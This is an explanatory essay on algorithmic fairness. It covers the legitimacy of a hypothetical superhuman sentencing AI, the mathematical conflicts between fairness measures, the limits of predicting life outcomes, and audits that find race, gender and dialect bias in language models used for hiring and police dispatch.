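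High accuracy also makes appeals harder to defend. Suppose the 304 people in group A with long sentences all appeal to a human panel that is right 90% of the time. The panel would correct about 6 of the judge's 7 mistakes, but it would also shorten the sentences of about 30 people who would reoffend. A court that cared only about preventing crime might abolish appeals. Their defenders have to argue that people are entitled to a hearing even when it makes decisions less accurate on average.

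### Government by someone answerable

Lazar thinks that people who govern others must be able to justify what they use their power for, how they use it, and why they are the ones who hold it. A wise and kind dictator may use his power for good ends, but his subjects still have good reason to overthrow him. The superhuman judge could similarly make excellent decisions using authority that no one granted or can withdraw.

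In a democracy, the right to govern comes from the public. Lazar argues that the public can properly give or withdraw that right only if a reasonably competent citizen can find out how officials use their power. Officials therefore owe an explanation mainly to the political community, not only to the person they sentence. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises his view that such an explanation must show which rules the system follows, that its training data is appropriate evidence, that its process is robust, and that it can make the right decisions for the right reasons.

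Software can also shift power to people the public never chose. Lazar observes that an individual could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Now the head of the company behind COMPAS could influence them by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, worries that eventually even the engineers will not understand the system. By "algocracy" he means government organised around algorithms that limit how far people can take part. He argues that legitimate public decisions must let people participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both. He distinguishes this problem from secrecy, because publishing a program does not help if no one can follow it. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts goods wherever there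 is space on the shelves. The workers know that this is efficient, but they cannot find anything without the software. A court that had used the superhuman judge for a generation might be just as dependent on it.

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, and that algorithms could catch more tax evaders or reduce the effect of officials' unconscious bias, so he does not conclude that governments should reject such systems. Other philosophers doubt that opacity is wrong in itself. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads officials to violate the public's rights or their own duties, and that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have those duties. Even if the superhuman judge has no such duties, the officials who gave it the power to sentence still have duties to the people it sends to prison.

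Another objection is that results matter more than explanations when the stakes are high. Most patients would choose a treatment that works over a less effective one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has clinical trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and a shared interest in the patient's recovery. A court could run something like a clinical trial by giving short sentences to a random sample of people whom the judge expects to reoffend, then counting how many do. Trust and a shared interest would be harder to supply, since they depend on the state that runs the prisons.

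The demand that an authority answer for its decisions is strongest for public institutions. Wang and colleagues expect less justification from a private company whose decision has minor consequences and whose customers can go elsewhere. A mortgage lender falls in between. In a monoculture, where lenders all rely on the same model, rejected applicants could not go elsewhere, and the lender would need to justify its decisions more as a government does.

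### How Americans weigh the trade-offs

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions. They recruited participants between April and August 2025 through Prolific, a website for paid research, and randomly gave each person one of four imaginary scenarios. Participants rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for a human or an automated system to assess someone's risk, and explained their answers. The table shows the share who found each at least somewhat acceptable.

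| Scenario | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |

The preference for humans was statistically significant in every scenario except insurance. Fewer than half accepted even a human assessment in the prison scenario, perhaps partly because a company, not a court, set the sentence in that scenario.

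Many of the participants' explanations resembled the philosophers' demands. Participants wanted someone to consider individual circumstances, such as those of young adults, immigrants and gig workers who have not had time to build a credit history. One said a risk assessment that was hard to understand would also be hard to appeal. Another, in the prison scenario, objected to treating a person's record as destiny. But participants also worried about human prejudice and moods, and some praised software for having no emotions.

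The researchers then made participants choose between competing goals. When fairness conflicted with accuracy, 80% in the prison scenario and 75% in the mortgage scenario chose the more accurate options, although these were moderately or strongly biased. The survey represented bias as software that favoured brunettes, and its only unbiased option gave "highly incorrect" results, so these figures do not show that most Americans would accept racial bias in return for accuracy. Some participants also thought that favouring one group was less harmful than marginalising another, although Bosri and colleagues point out that the consequences are much the same.

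Other choices depended more on the setting. In one trade-off, participants weighed fairness against the risk that an employee could discover whether a particular person's sensitive data had been used to train the system. In the prison scenario 63% put fairness first, while in the mortgage scenario 60% put privacy first. When fairness conflicted with protection against tampering, 60% chose protection in the prison scenario and 67% in the mortgage scenario. Each participant saw only half the trade-offs, so each percentage probably comes from about 100 answers. The survey also did not ask about software that is nearly always right, and some participants who preferred humans might have trusted the superhuman judge.

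### What more capable AI could provide

More capable AI could also help the people it judges. The thief might have an AI assistant that reads the judgment, finds the mistaken identity and drafts his appeal. Danaher considered such assistants and doubted that they would restore people's control, because governments and companies would still have far more data and most people would have to rely on an assistant that someone else had designed. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that two common ways of explaining algorithms, publishing details of the system and telling a person what would have changed the decision, also create new forms of dependence. An assistant could still catch a factual error that the thief would have missed.

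Greater capability could therefore meet most of the demand for individual attention. It could also meet much of the demand for reasons, if researchers find a reliable way to check that a system's stated reasons are the real ones. It could not meet the demand that punishment depend on past conduct, because even a more accurate forecast is about future conduct. It also could not make the judge answerable to the public. A legislature could restrict the superhuman judge to bail and parole, where the law already relies on predictions, and keep the power to shut it down, but it could do the same with a much less capable system.

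## Whether better prediction removes unfairness

The superhuman judge could satisfy all three measures of fairness because the thought experiment gave both groups the same base rate. Real groups often have different base rates, which mathematically limits what an imperfect predictor can equalise. This limit's importance for a more capable system depends on how close to perfect its predictions can get, and even perfect predictions help only if the system predicts the right thing.

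### Why the measures conflict

The COMPAS scores were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants but had unequal error rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why an imperfect program could not have avoided this. Her equation connects four numbers that describe any yes-or-no prediction about a group. For a court that flags the defendants it expects to reoffend, they are:

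- *p*, the base rate: the share of the group who would reoffend
- TPR, the true positive rate: of those who would reoffend, the share the court flags
- PPV, the positive predictive value: of those the court flags, the share who would reoffend
- FPR, the false positive rate: of those who would not reoffend, the share the court flags anyway

The equation is:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

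The formula follows from counting people. The true positive rate (TPR) is the number of correct flags per reoffender. Multiplying it by the middle term, the number of wrong flags per correct flag, gives the number of wrong flags per reoffender. Multiplying that by the first term, the number of reoffenders per non-reoffender, gives the number of wrong flags per non-reoffender, which is the false positive rate.

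Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants have base rates of 50% and 20%. The table compares a court whose PPV and TPR are both 80% with one whose PPV and TPR are both 95%.

| PPV and TPR | Group | Would reoffend | Correctly flagged | Would not reoffend | Wrongly flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | A | 500 | 400 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 80% | B | 200 | 160 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 95% | A | 500 | 475 | 500 | 25 | 5% |
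| 95% | B | 200 | 190 | 800 | 10 | 1.25% |

The better predictor cuts the gap in false positive rates from 15 percentage points to 3.75, and the number of people wrongly flagged from 140 to 35. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are still four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. That ratio comes entirely from the base rates, so it stays the same as long as some people are wrongly flagged.

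Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap affects sentences. If a flag adds a fixed period to a sentence, the average difference between the groups is that period multiplied by the gap. With the superhuman judge's extra 33 months, people in group A who would not reoffend would serve about five months more on average than their counterparts in group B at the lower accuracy, and about five weeks more at the higher accuracy.

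A court could equalise the error rates instead, but its flags would then be less reliable for group B. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, a flag would be right 80% of the time in group A and 50% in group B. If those rates improved to 95% and 5%, a flag would be right 95% of the time in group A and 83% in group B.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants counted as reoffenders. These figures measure arrests and include the extra reoffenders that Barenstein later found, so they are a poor guide to the true difference in offending. But any difference in the recorded base rates is enough to create the conflict.

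Chouldechova's equation covers yes-or-no predictions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that state a probability. It uses three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who would reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who would not. A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

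In the same two groups, calibrated scores add up to the number of people who would reoffend, which is 500 in group A and 200 in group B. Suppose those people have an average score of 0.8 in both groups. In group A their scores add up to 400, which leaves 100 to share among the 500 who would not reoffend, an average of 0.2. In group B their scores add up to 160, which leaves 40 to share among 800 people, an average of 0.05. These two averages become equal only when everyone who would reoffend scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

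Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. Their results apply to any method, including a human judge's, so a more intelligent system can get around them only by predicting more accurately.

Even perfect prediction does not produce equal approval rates when base rates differ. In the loan example, a lender with perfect predictions would approve exactly the people who would repay, so the approval gap would fall from 40 points to 20.

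None of this proves that fairness is impossible. Ben Green and Lily Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that treating a conflict between statistical measures as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Hedden sees no dilemma because he thinks fairness requires only calibration. But a bank or court that promises to meet every measure usually can't keep that promise, whatever software it uses.

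### Which errors a better model can reduce

Some gaps come from faults that developers can fix. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divided the difference between two groups' error rates into three parts:

- Bias, which here has a purely statistical meaning, is error from a model that is too rigid to fit the real pattern, like a straight line drawn through a curve.
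- Variance is error that arises because the model learned from one limited sample and would have made different predictions after learning from another.
- Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the same information, because people who look identical in the data go on to do different things.

Invented figures for a lender show how these add up. Each percentage is a share of the group's applicants whom the lender misjudges.

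| Source of error | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 2% | 3% | 1 | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 2% | 5% | 3 | More past cases, especially from group B |
| Noise | 6% | 10% | 4 | New information about applicants |
| Total | 10% | 18% | 8 | |

With an ideal model and unlimited past cases, the lender would misjudge 6% of group A and 10% of group B. Chen and colleagues proved that closing the remaining gap requires either new information or less accurate predictions. Group B's noise might be higher because its members pay in cash more often, which leaves less in their credit files. A record of rent payments might then help more than any improvement to the model.

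Differences in noise and bias between groups can also offset each other, so a better model may widen the gap in error rates. Suppose an old model misjudges 12% of group A, with 6 points from noise and 6 from bias, and 13% of group B, with 10 points from noise and 3 from bias. An ideal model would remove the bias but not the noise, reducing the errors to 6% and 10%. Both groups would get better predictions, but the gap would grow from 1 point to 4.

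Chen and colleagues applied their method to predictions of income, book ratings and deaths in intensive care. Among cancer patients, the accuracy of the death predictions varied by up to 20% between protected groups. The researchers suggest looking for clusters of similar people where the gap in accuracy is largest, then collecting the information that would distinguish those people from one another.

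Noise also affects who gets a scarce place. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that people in a group whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores. A hospital that admits only the patients with the highest scores is therefore likely to admit too few from that group.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Lazar and Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve its predictions for that group without unreasonably worsening those for others. On this view, if group B is disadvantaged, the lender would be at fault for the 4 points that come from bias and variance, and for any noise it could remove at reasonable cost.

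More capable AI should reduce bias and variance more than noise. A language model can apply patterns from its general training to a task with few past cases, but it can reduce noise only by using information that older models could not, such as free text.

### How predictable people's lives are

Noise limits how close any system can come to perfect prediction. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of this limit, the Fragile Families Challenge. In the challenge, 160 teams used data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

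The researchers measured accuracy by R², which is 0 for a prediction no better than guessing the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best result was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did only slightly worse. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the truth, so a more sophisticated method of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

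Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). One girl's grades fell sharply after her father died and her mother became depressed. A boy called Charles had predicted grades of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75, because he spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Both events happened after the last data the teams could use were collected.

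Other children had received help that no survey question covered, such as that of an elderly neighbour who got a girl ready for school each morning. Researchers could ask about more of these things, but each new variable makes learning harder. Even if all 12,942 variables had been yes-or-no questions, the possible combinations of answers would have far outnumbered the people who have ever lived.

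Later work has broadly confirmed these results. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Household income was an exception, with an R² of 0.53. They used established methods and did not test language models.

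*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which adults would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The contest used the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate (TPR) and positive predictive value (PPV) and is 1 for a perfect prediction. The best entry used decision trees and government records on about 6 million people, and scored 0.59. A language model trained further on life histories from these records scored 0.57. Adding training cases beyond about 100,000 people made little difference.

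The survey had known outcomes for only 1,382 people, but its best predictions scored 0.76, largely because it asked whether people intended to have children. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates that score, but the survey model also did better when the researchers compared the two models on the same people. One useful question improved prediction more than millions of additional records did, as Chen and colleagues' division of errors would suggest.

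Sivak and colleagues also estimated how far chance limits these predictions. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception determined who had a child. Even a model given every factor except luck would score between 0.88 and 0.96 on a population like the one in the government records. If reoffending had the same ceiling, and PPV and TPR were equal to each other, the two false positive rates in the court example would be 12% and 3% at the lower end of that range, and 4% and 1% at the upper end. Crime may be more or less predictable than births, and chance in other parts of life, which the simulation left out, would lower the ceiling.

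Some results are more favourable to language models. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. The model predicted the next recorded event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. But some of these events follow almost automatically from others, as the end of military service follows its start, so the task is easier than predicting an eviction.

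In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models could predict answers and choices withheld from people's records. On average across 29 areas of behaviour, leading general-purpose models were right 39% to 42% of the time, and a model the researchers built for the task was right 50% of the time. Most of the questions came from surveys, so the results are weak evidence of how well models can predict loan defaults or arrests.

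These studies do not establish a limit on what superintelligence could predict, since it might extract much more from the same records. But data collected when a child is nine cannot reveal a father's unexpected death three years later. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions over very short periods, or when an outcome's past value is a good guide to its future value. For decisions that rely on such predictions, better AI might almost remove the conflict between fairness measures. Whether someone will commit a crime in the next two years probably depends much more on chance.

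### A perfect prediction of the wrong target

Suppose an employer wants good engineers and trains a model to predict which applicants would be promoted within three years. 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 in each group would do the job well. The managers favour men, so they would promote 40 of the good men but only 20 of the good women, and nobody else. The model predicts promotions perfectly.

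| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 50 | 50 |
| Would win promotion, so the model recommends them | 40 | 20 |
| Would do the job well, but the model rejects them | 10 (20%) | 30 (60%) |

The model predicts promotions without mistakes, so its error rates and reliability by that measure are the same for men and women. But it rejects three times as many good women as good men. A much weaker model that predicted ability could do better. If it recognised 70% of the good engineers in each group, it would reject 15 good men and 15 good women, although it would probably also recommend some poor engineers. The health-care algorithm also had the wrong target, because it predicted the cost of care instead of illness.

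Chen and colleagues' division of errors cannot detect this fault because they left biased records out of their analysis. An auditor who checks a model against the same records would miss it too. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) argues that for this reason nobody can measure the fairness of COMPAS without better evidence of who committed crimes.

Extra information can even make predictions of crime worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer crimes to get the same record there. But heavy policing also makes another arrest more likely. If a court adds the neighbourhood to its model, the model will predict arrests more accurately and give this person a higher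 risk score, even though they are less likely than the other to commit a crime.

The article proves that a model should leave out a piece of information if, after accounting for everything else, that information is associated with a higher chance of the recorded outcome but a lower chance of the real one, or the reverse. This happens when a neighbourhood has little effect on crime but a large effect on arrests. More data and a more powerful model would then improve the court's published accuracy while making its decisions worse.

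### Whether an advanced system could notice

A defender of advanced AI could reply that the employer's model was too narrow to detect the problem. It had a list of promotions to predict but no information about how managers had decided them. A language model's training text probably includes articles about biased promotions and about the health-care algorithm. If the employer asked such a model to design the hiring system, it might warn that promotions partly reflect managers' preferences and suggest predicting something else.

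A model that warned users about a flawed target would offer a real advantage, since a warning takes almost no effort and the makers of the health-care algorithm found a better target soon after researchers showed them the fault. Researchers could test how reliable such warnings are by giving a model a dataset with a flawed target and an ordinary request to build a predictor, then counting how often it mentions the flaw without being asked.

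Suspecting that a prediction target is wrong is easier than measuring the error. As *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out, researchers rarely have data on the true outcome, so they often choose what information to use based on assumptions they cannot check. An advanced system with only arrest records would have the same problem, though it could recommend collecting other evidence, as human researchers have done. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Other researchers estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods for the same amount of speeding.

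Sometimes no true outcome exists for a system to predict. An employer might define a good engineer as someone who writes code quickly, helps colleagues or stays for ten years, depending on what it values, and each definition may favour different applicants. An advanced system could explain the consequences of each definition, but if the system chose one itself, the employer would have handed over the decision about what counts as good work.

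The employer must also be willing to act on a warning. The Australian government ignored the ones it received about Robodebt for years.

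## What tests of successive AI models show

Researchers test whether more capable language models treat people more equally by giving several models the same cases and comparing the answers, because the theorems about prediction do not settle the question.

If a newer model discriminates less than an older one in these comparisons, several changes could be the reason. The newer model is usually more capable, and it may be larger, meaning that it has more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its developer has probably also done more to train it against bias, for example by using people's ratings of its answers. The test may also have missed the discrimination that remains.

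### Fourteen models and the same résumés

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a paired audit of 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They invented four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, one application at a time. The researchers told it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a telephone interview.

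The table shows eight of the models. A positive gap favours white applicants or men, and an asterisk marks a gap that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Released | "Yes" answers in the race test | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
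| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by 2.12 points, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. Because it accepted nearly every applicant, that gap meant it rejected Black applicants roughly a quarter more often than white ones. Of the 13 later models, four had no clear gap and nine favoured Black names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of those nine results could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured men, and ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women.

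The old form of discrimination disappeared from this test, but some models instead preferred Black applicants or women because of their names, which is also disparate treatment. Some of the new gaps, such as Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women, are larger than the old ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that training against bias first overcorrected and then settled close to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that pattern, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, does not.

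A model can also treat individuals unequally when the overall gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants in a pair different answers in 1,775 cases (7.4%). The answers favored the white applicant in 871 of these and the Black applicant in 904, so the differences almost cancelled out. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in only 5.8% of pairs, partly because it refused so few people. Some of these reversals may be random, or may reflect something about a name other than race. Medical audits have found the same kind of instability. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of emergency triage decisions in five commercial models.

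The audit has only one model from 2023, so its contrast between generations depends on GPT-3.5-turbo being typical of its time. Several of the newer models are the small, cheap versions in their families. The models gave one-word answers without explanation, and the researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can do before they answer. An employer who leaves the reasoning on might get different results.

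### Other comparisons between generations

Other tests suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo was not typical. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025), a study done with the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 70 written requests, such as applications for a loan, a visa or parole, each with arguments for and against. It varied the person's age, sex and background, either by stating them or by using a name that suggested them. Both models favoured women, younger people and African Americans. In the résumé test, which asked different questions, a model from the same family had preferred white names.

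Huijzer and Chen also cite two earlier studies of models from 2023, which found bias in opposite directions. Lippens found that GPT-4 rated the résumés of African Americans and Moroccans lower, while Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2 favoured minority groups.

Whether discrimination grew between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o depends on how one measures it. For a typical request in English from a 65-year-old man, Huijzer and Chen's statistical model implies that GPT-3.5 had a 52% chance of saying yes if the text described him as European-American and a 56% chance if it described him as African-American. For GPT-4o, the figures are 88% and 91%, so the gap shrank from about 4 percentage points to 3. But because GPT-4o refused so few requests, being described as African-American reduced the chance of a refusal by about 25%, compared with about 8% for GPT-3.5.

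*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) asked five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, to invent characters, and measured how strongly the characters' traits depended on their name, ethnicity or sexual orientation. These links mostly weakened up to GPT-4o, then often strengthened again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. This counts against the idea that each new model is less biased than the last. It does not contradict the résumé audit, because inventing a character is not a decision about a real person.

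The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how much a model discriminates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested recruitment with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to use. Gender bias depended on whether an advertisement stressed assertiveness or cooperation, and racial bias on whether its language was inclusive or culturally coded. An audit that uses the same short format for every advertisement, as Gao and colleagues' did, would not detect this.

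### What training against bias has left in place

Names are the best-known signal in research on hiring discrimination, so developers have had strong reason to correct for them. Dialect is a less obvious signal. African American English is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. For example, a speaker might say "he be working" to mean that someone works regularly.

In a 2024 *Nature* study, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models pairs of texts, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked what kind of person would write each. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the models attached more negative traits, such as laziness, to the writers of the African American English texts. Using larger models or training on human feedback did not reliably reduce this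 bias and sometimes made it worse. When Hofmann and colleagues mentioned race openly, the models described African Americans in comparatively positive terms. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were recent models trained with human feedback.

Those models are now old, but a much newer test found a similar contrast. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one experiment he changed only the name in a short introduction, and in another only the dialect. He then asked the models whether the person was probably, for example, hireable, intelligent or lazy.

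| Change to the text | Effect on "hireable" answers (average of 19 models) | Models with an effect in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Black name instead of white name | +3.1 points | 19 |
| Arab name instead of white name | +7.6 points | 19 |
| African American English instead of standard English | −30.5 points | 19 |

The advantage for Black names was too small to be statistically significant in any single model, but it appeared in all of them. The penalty for dialect was about ten times as large. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see and left the rest. Other results in the names experiment support this explanation. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined but more hireable.

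A name carries no information about someone's work, whereas an employer may reasonably want a formal style in a written introduction. That could excuse some of the penalty, but not all of it. Llama 4 Maverick linked 22% of the texts in African American English with prison, but none of the standard versions. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), a small test with 15 pairs of sentences, Claude Haiku assigned speakers of African American English the job of janitor 14 times and software engineer once. For the standard versions, it chose janitor 8 times and software engineer 7 times.

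The size of the penalty may partly reflect the way Törnberg presented the texts. The dialect experiment used only 15 introductions, and each model saw them in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects. Kondapally and colleagues found that models show more bias against African American English when they see both dialects together. They asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness, first one tweet at a time and then with both versions side by side. In DeepSeek-V3, the standardised difference between the two versions was on average 52% larger side by side. Recruiters who ask a model to rank 50 applicants also have it compare them with one another, so they can expect more bias than if it rated each applicant separately.

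Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same rating. When the model was shown the tweets separately, the training narrowed the difference for some traits but widened it for others. When it was shown them side by side, the results were inconsistent. The résumé audits also suggest that training against bias can change a model's behaviour, but the change may not carry over to another signal or another way of asking.

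### Whether larger models are more biased

Comparing a small and a large model from the same family is the simplest way to isolate the effect of size, because developers usually train both in much the same way. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) did this for four families. They paired 350 Wikipedia passages written in seven German dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German, with standard German versions. They presented each pair to a model as the work of two writers and asked it to decide, for example, which writer should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. In a separate test, they described the writers as users of a dialect or of standard German without showing any text.

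The researchers compared the larger and smaller model in each family on six stereotypes, which gave 24 comparisons for each test. When the models saw the passages, 22 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the larger model was more biased in all of them. When the models saw only the labels, 18 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the larger model was more biased in 17. The larger models were also more biased in most cases when asked to match adjectives to the writers, though the results were less uniform. In more than 95% of its decisions about the passages, GPT-5 Mini, which was not part of the size comparison, followed the stereotype that dialect speakers are uneducated.

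Bui and colleagues suspect that larger models are more biased because they have learned more, including more about what people think of dialects. *DialectLLM* (2026) offers some support, finding that larger models were better at identifying varieties of English. A very small model mostly labelled them American or British, while Claude Opus 4.1 could usually tell them apart. A model that cannot recognise a dialect cannot apply a stereotype about its speakers, which may explain a small model's low bias. Bui and colleagues also added random errors to the standard passages to test whether the models were reacting only to unusual spelling. For almost every stereotype, real dialect produced more bias than the errors did.

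The decisions in this study were artificial. An employer rarely has to send one of two people to a farm and the other to a psychiatric clinic. The model was also not supposed to answer that the passages gave no basis for a choice. The result shows which way a model leans when it has to discriminate, and larger models leaned more consistently.

Size does not increase every kind of bias. In the résumé audit, the smaller Llama model favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while one almost nine times as large had no clear racial gap, although the two also came from different versions. *AfriStereo* (2025) tested 11 fairly small models for stereotypes about Africans and found bias at every size. The bias was at least as strong in models from 2023 and 2024 as in those from 2019 to 2022. Larger models are probably better at detecting who someone is, and their training then affects what they do with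 that information. Developers have worked hard on bias by race and sex, but Bui and colleagues point out that they have largely overlooked dialect.

### Ambiguous calls to the police

The résumé audit had no correct answers, because an employer could reasonably interview either applicant or neither. Bias might matter less when the facts determine the decision. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used 15 imaginary emergency calls, each written in two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether the suspect wore Islamic dress. The models assigned each call a priority from 1, for no police response, to 5, for a specialised response.

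In the six calls that described violence in progress, the detail changed the priority by an average of 0.015 levels. In the nine calls that were more ambiguous, such as a report of a man loitering near a monument, the average change was 0.207 levels. All 34 changes of half a level or more came from these ambiguous calls. Guey and colleagues note that human dispatchers also disagree most about calls like these.

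The direction of the bias varied. When a man left a bag at a subway station and walked away, signs that he was Muslim raised the call's priority by an average of 0.385 levels in English. When he loitered near a monument, the same signs lowered the average priority, mainly because of a few models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the loitering call 1.67 levels lower if the man appeared to be Muslim. The models also tended to treat a report of being followed home as less urgent when the caller described the follower as a Black man. This could reflect training that discourages models from treating race as a sign of danger. If so, the training would disadvantage the frightened caller.

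Differences based on gender were about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while those based on race were about twice as large in English as in Mandarin.

The study did not compare generations of models, but it shows that a model can do well on one bias test and badly on another. Llama 4 Maverick was the least biased of the 11 models the study tested, with an average change of 0.033 levels. In Törnberg's dialect experiment, it was an extreme case, with significant bias on 15 of 16 questions. A police department and an employer could read different audits and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

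### Models used as agents

Chan and colleagues gave reasons to expect more harm from systems that choose their own steps. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this prediction, that gaps between groups grow as a model does more before it decides. They gave four models invented cases in hiring, lending and medical triage, and changed only the name, to suggest a man or woman who was white, Black or Hispanic. The models decided at once, reasoned first, staged a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or could ask for more information.

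Across 7,909 decisions, the differences between groups did not rise steadily from one condition to the next. In four of the 34 combinations of model, task and condition, the names had a consistent effect on the scores. All four were in hiring, and white men scored lowest each time, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale.

An earlier draft of the article reported a substantial disparity because of a statistical mistake. The researchers had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same case. By chance alone, the gap between the highest and lowest of six numbers tends to be larger than the gap between two. If you roll two dice, the results differ by 1.9 on average, but if you roll six, the highest and lowest differ by 4.1. For the kind of random variation expected in the scores, chance alone would produce a ratio of about 2.25,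 and the draft had reported 2.4. The researchers corrected the mistake themselves and warned that other benchmarks may contain it.

The test provides little evidence about real agents. Each condition was a single request to a model, which never searched for anything, used a tool or received the information it asked for. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few cases to rule out the prediction. They also cite two results that point to possible problems in more realistic settings. Karvonen and Marks found that telling a model not to discriminate worked in simple hiring tests but stopped working when they added realistic detail. Madigan and colleagues simulated several agents scoring credit together and found bias that they could not trace to any one agent.

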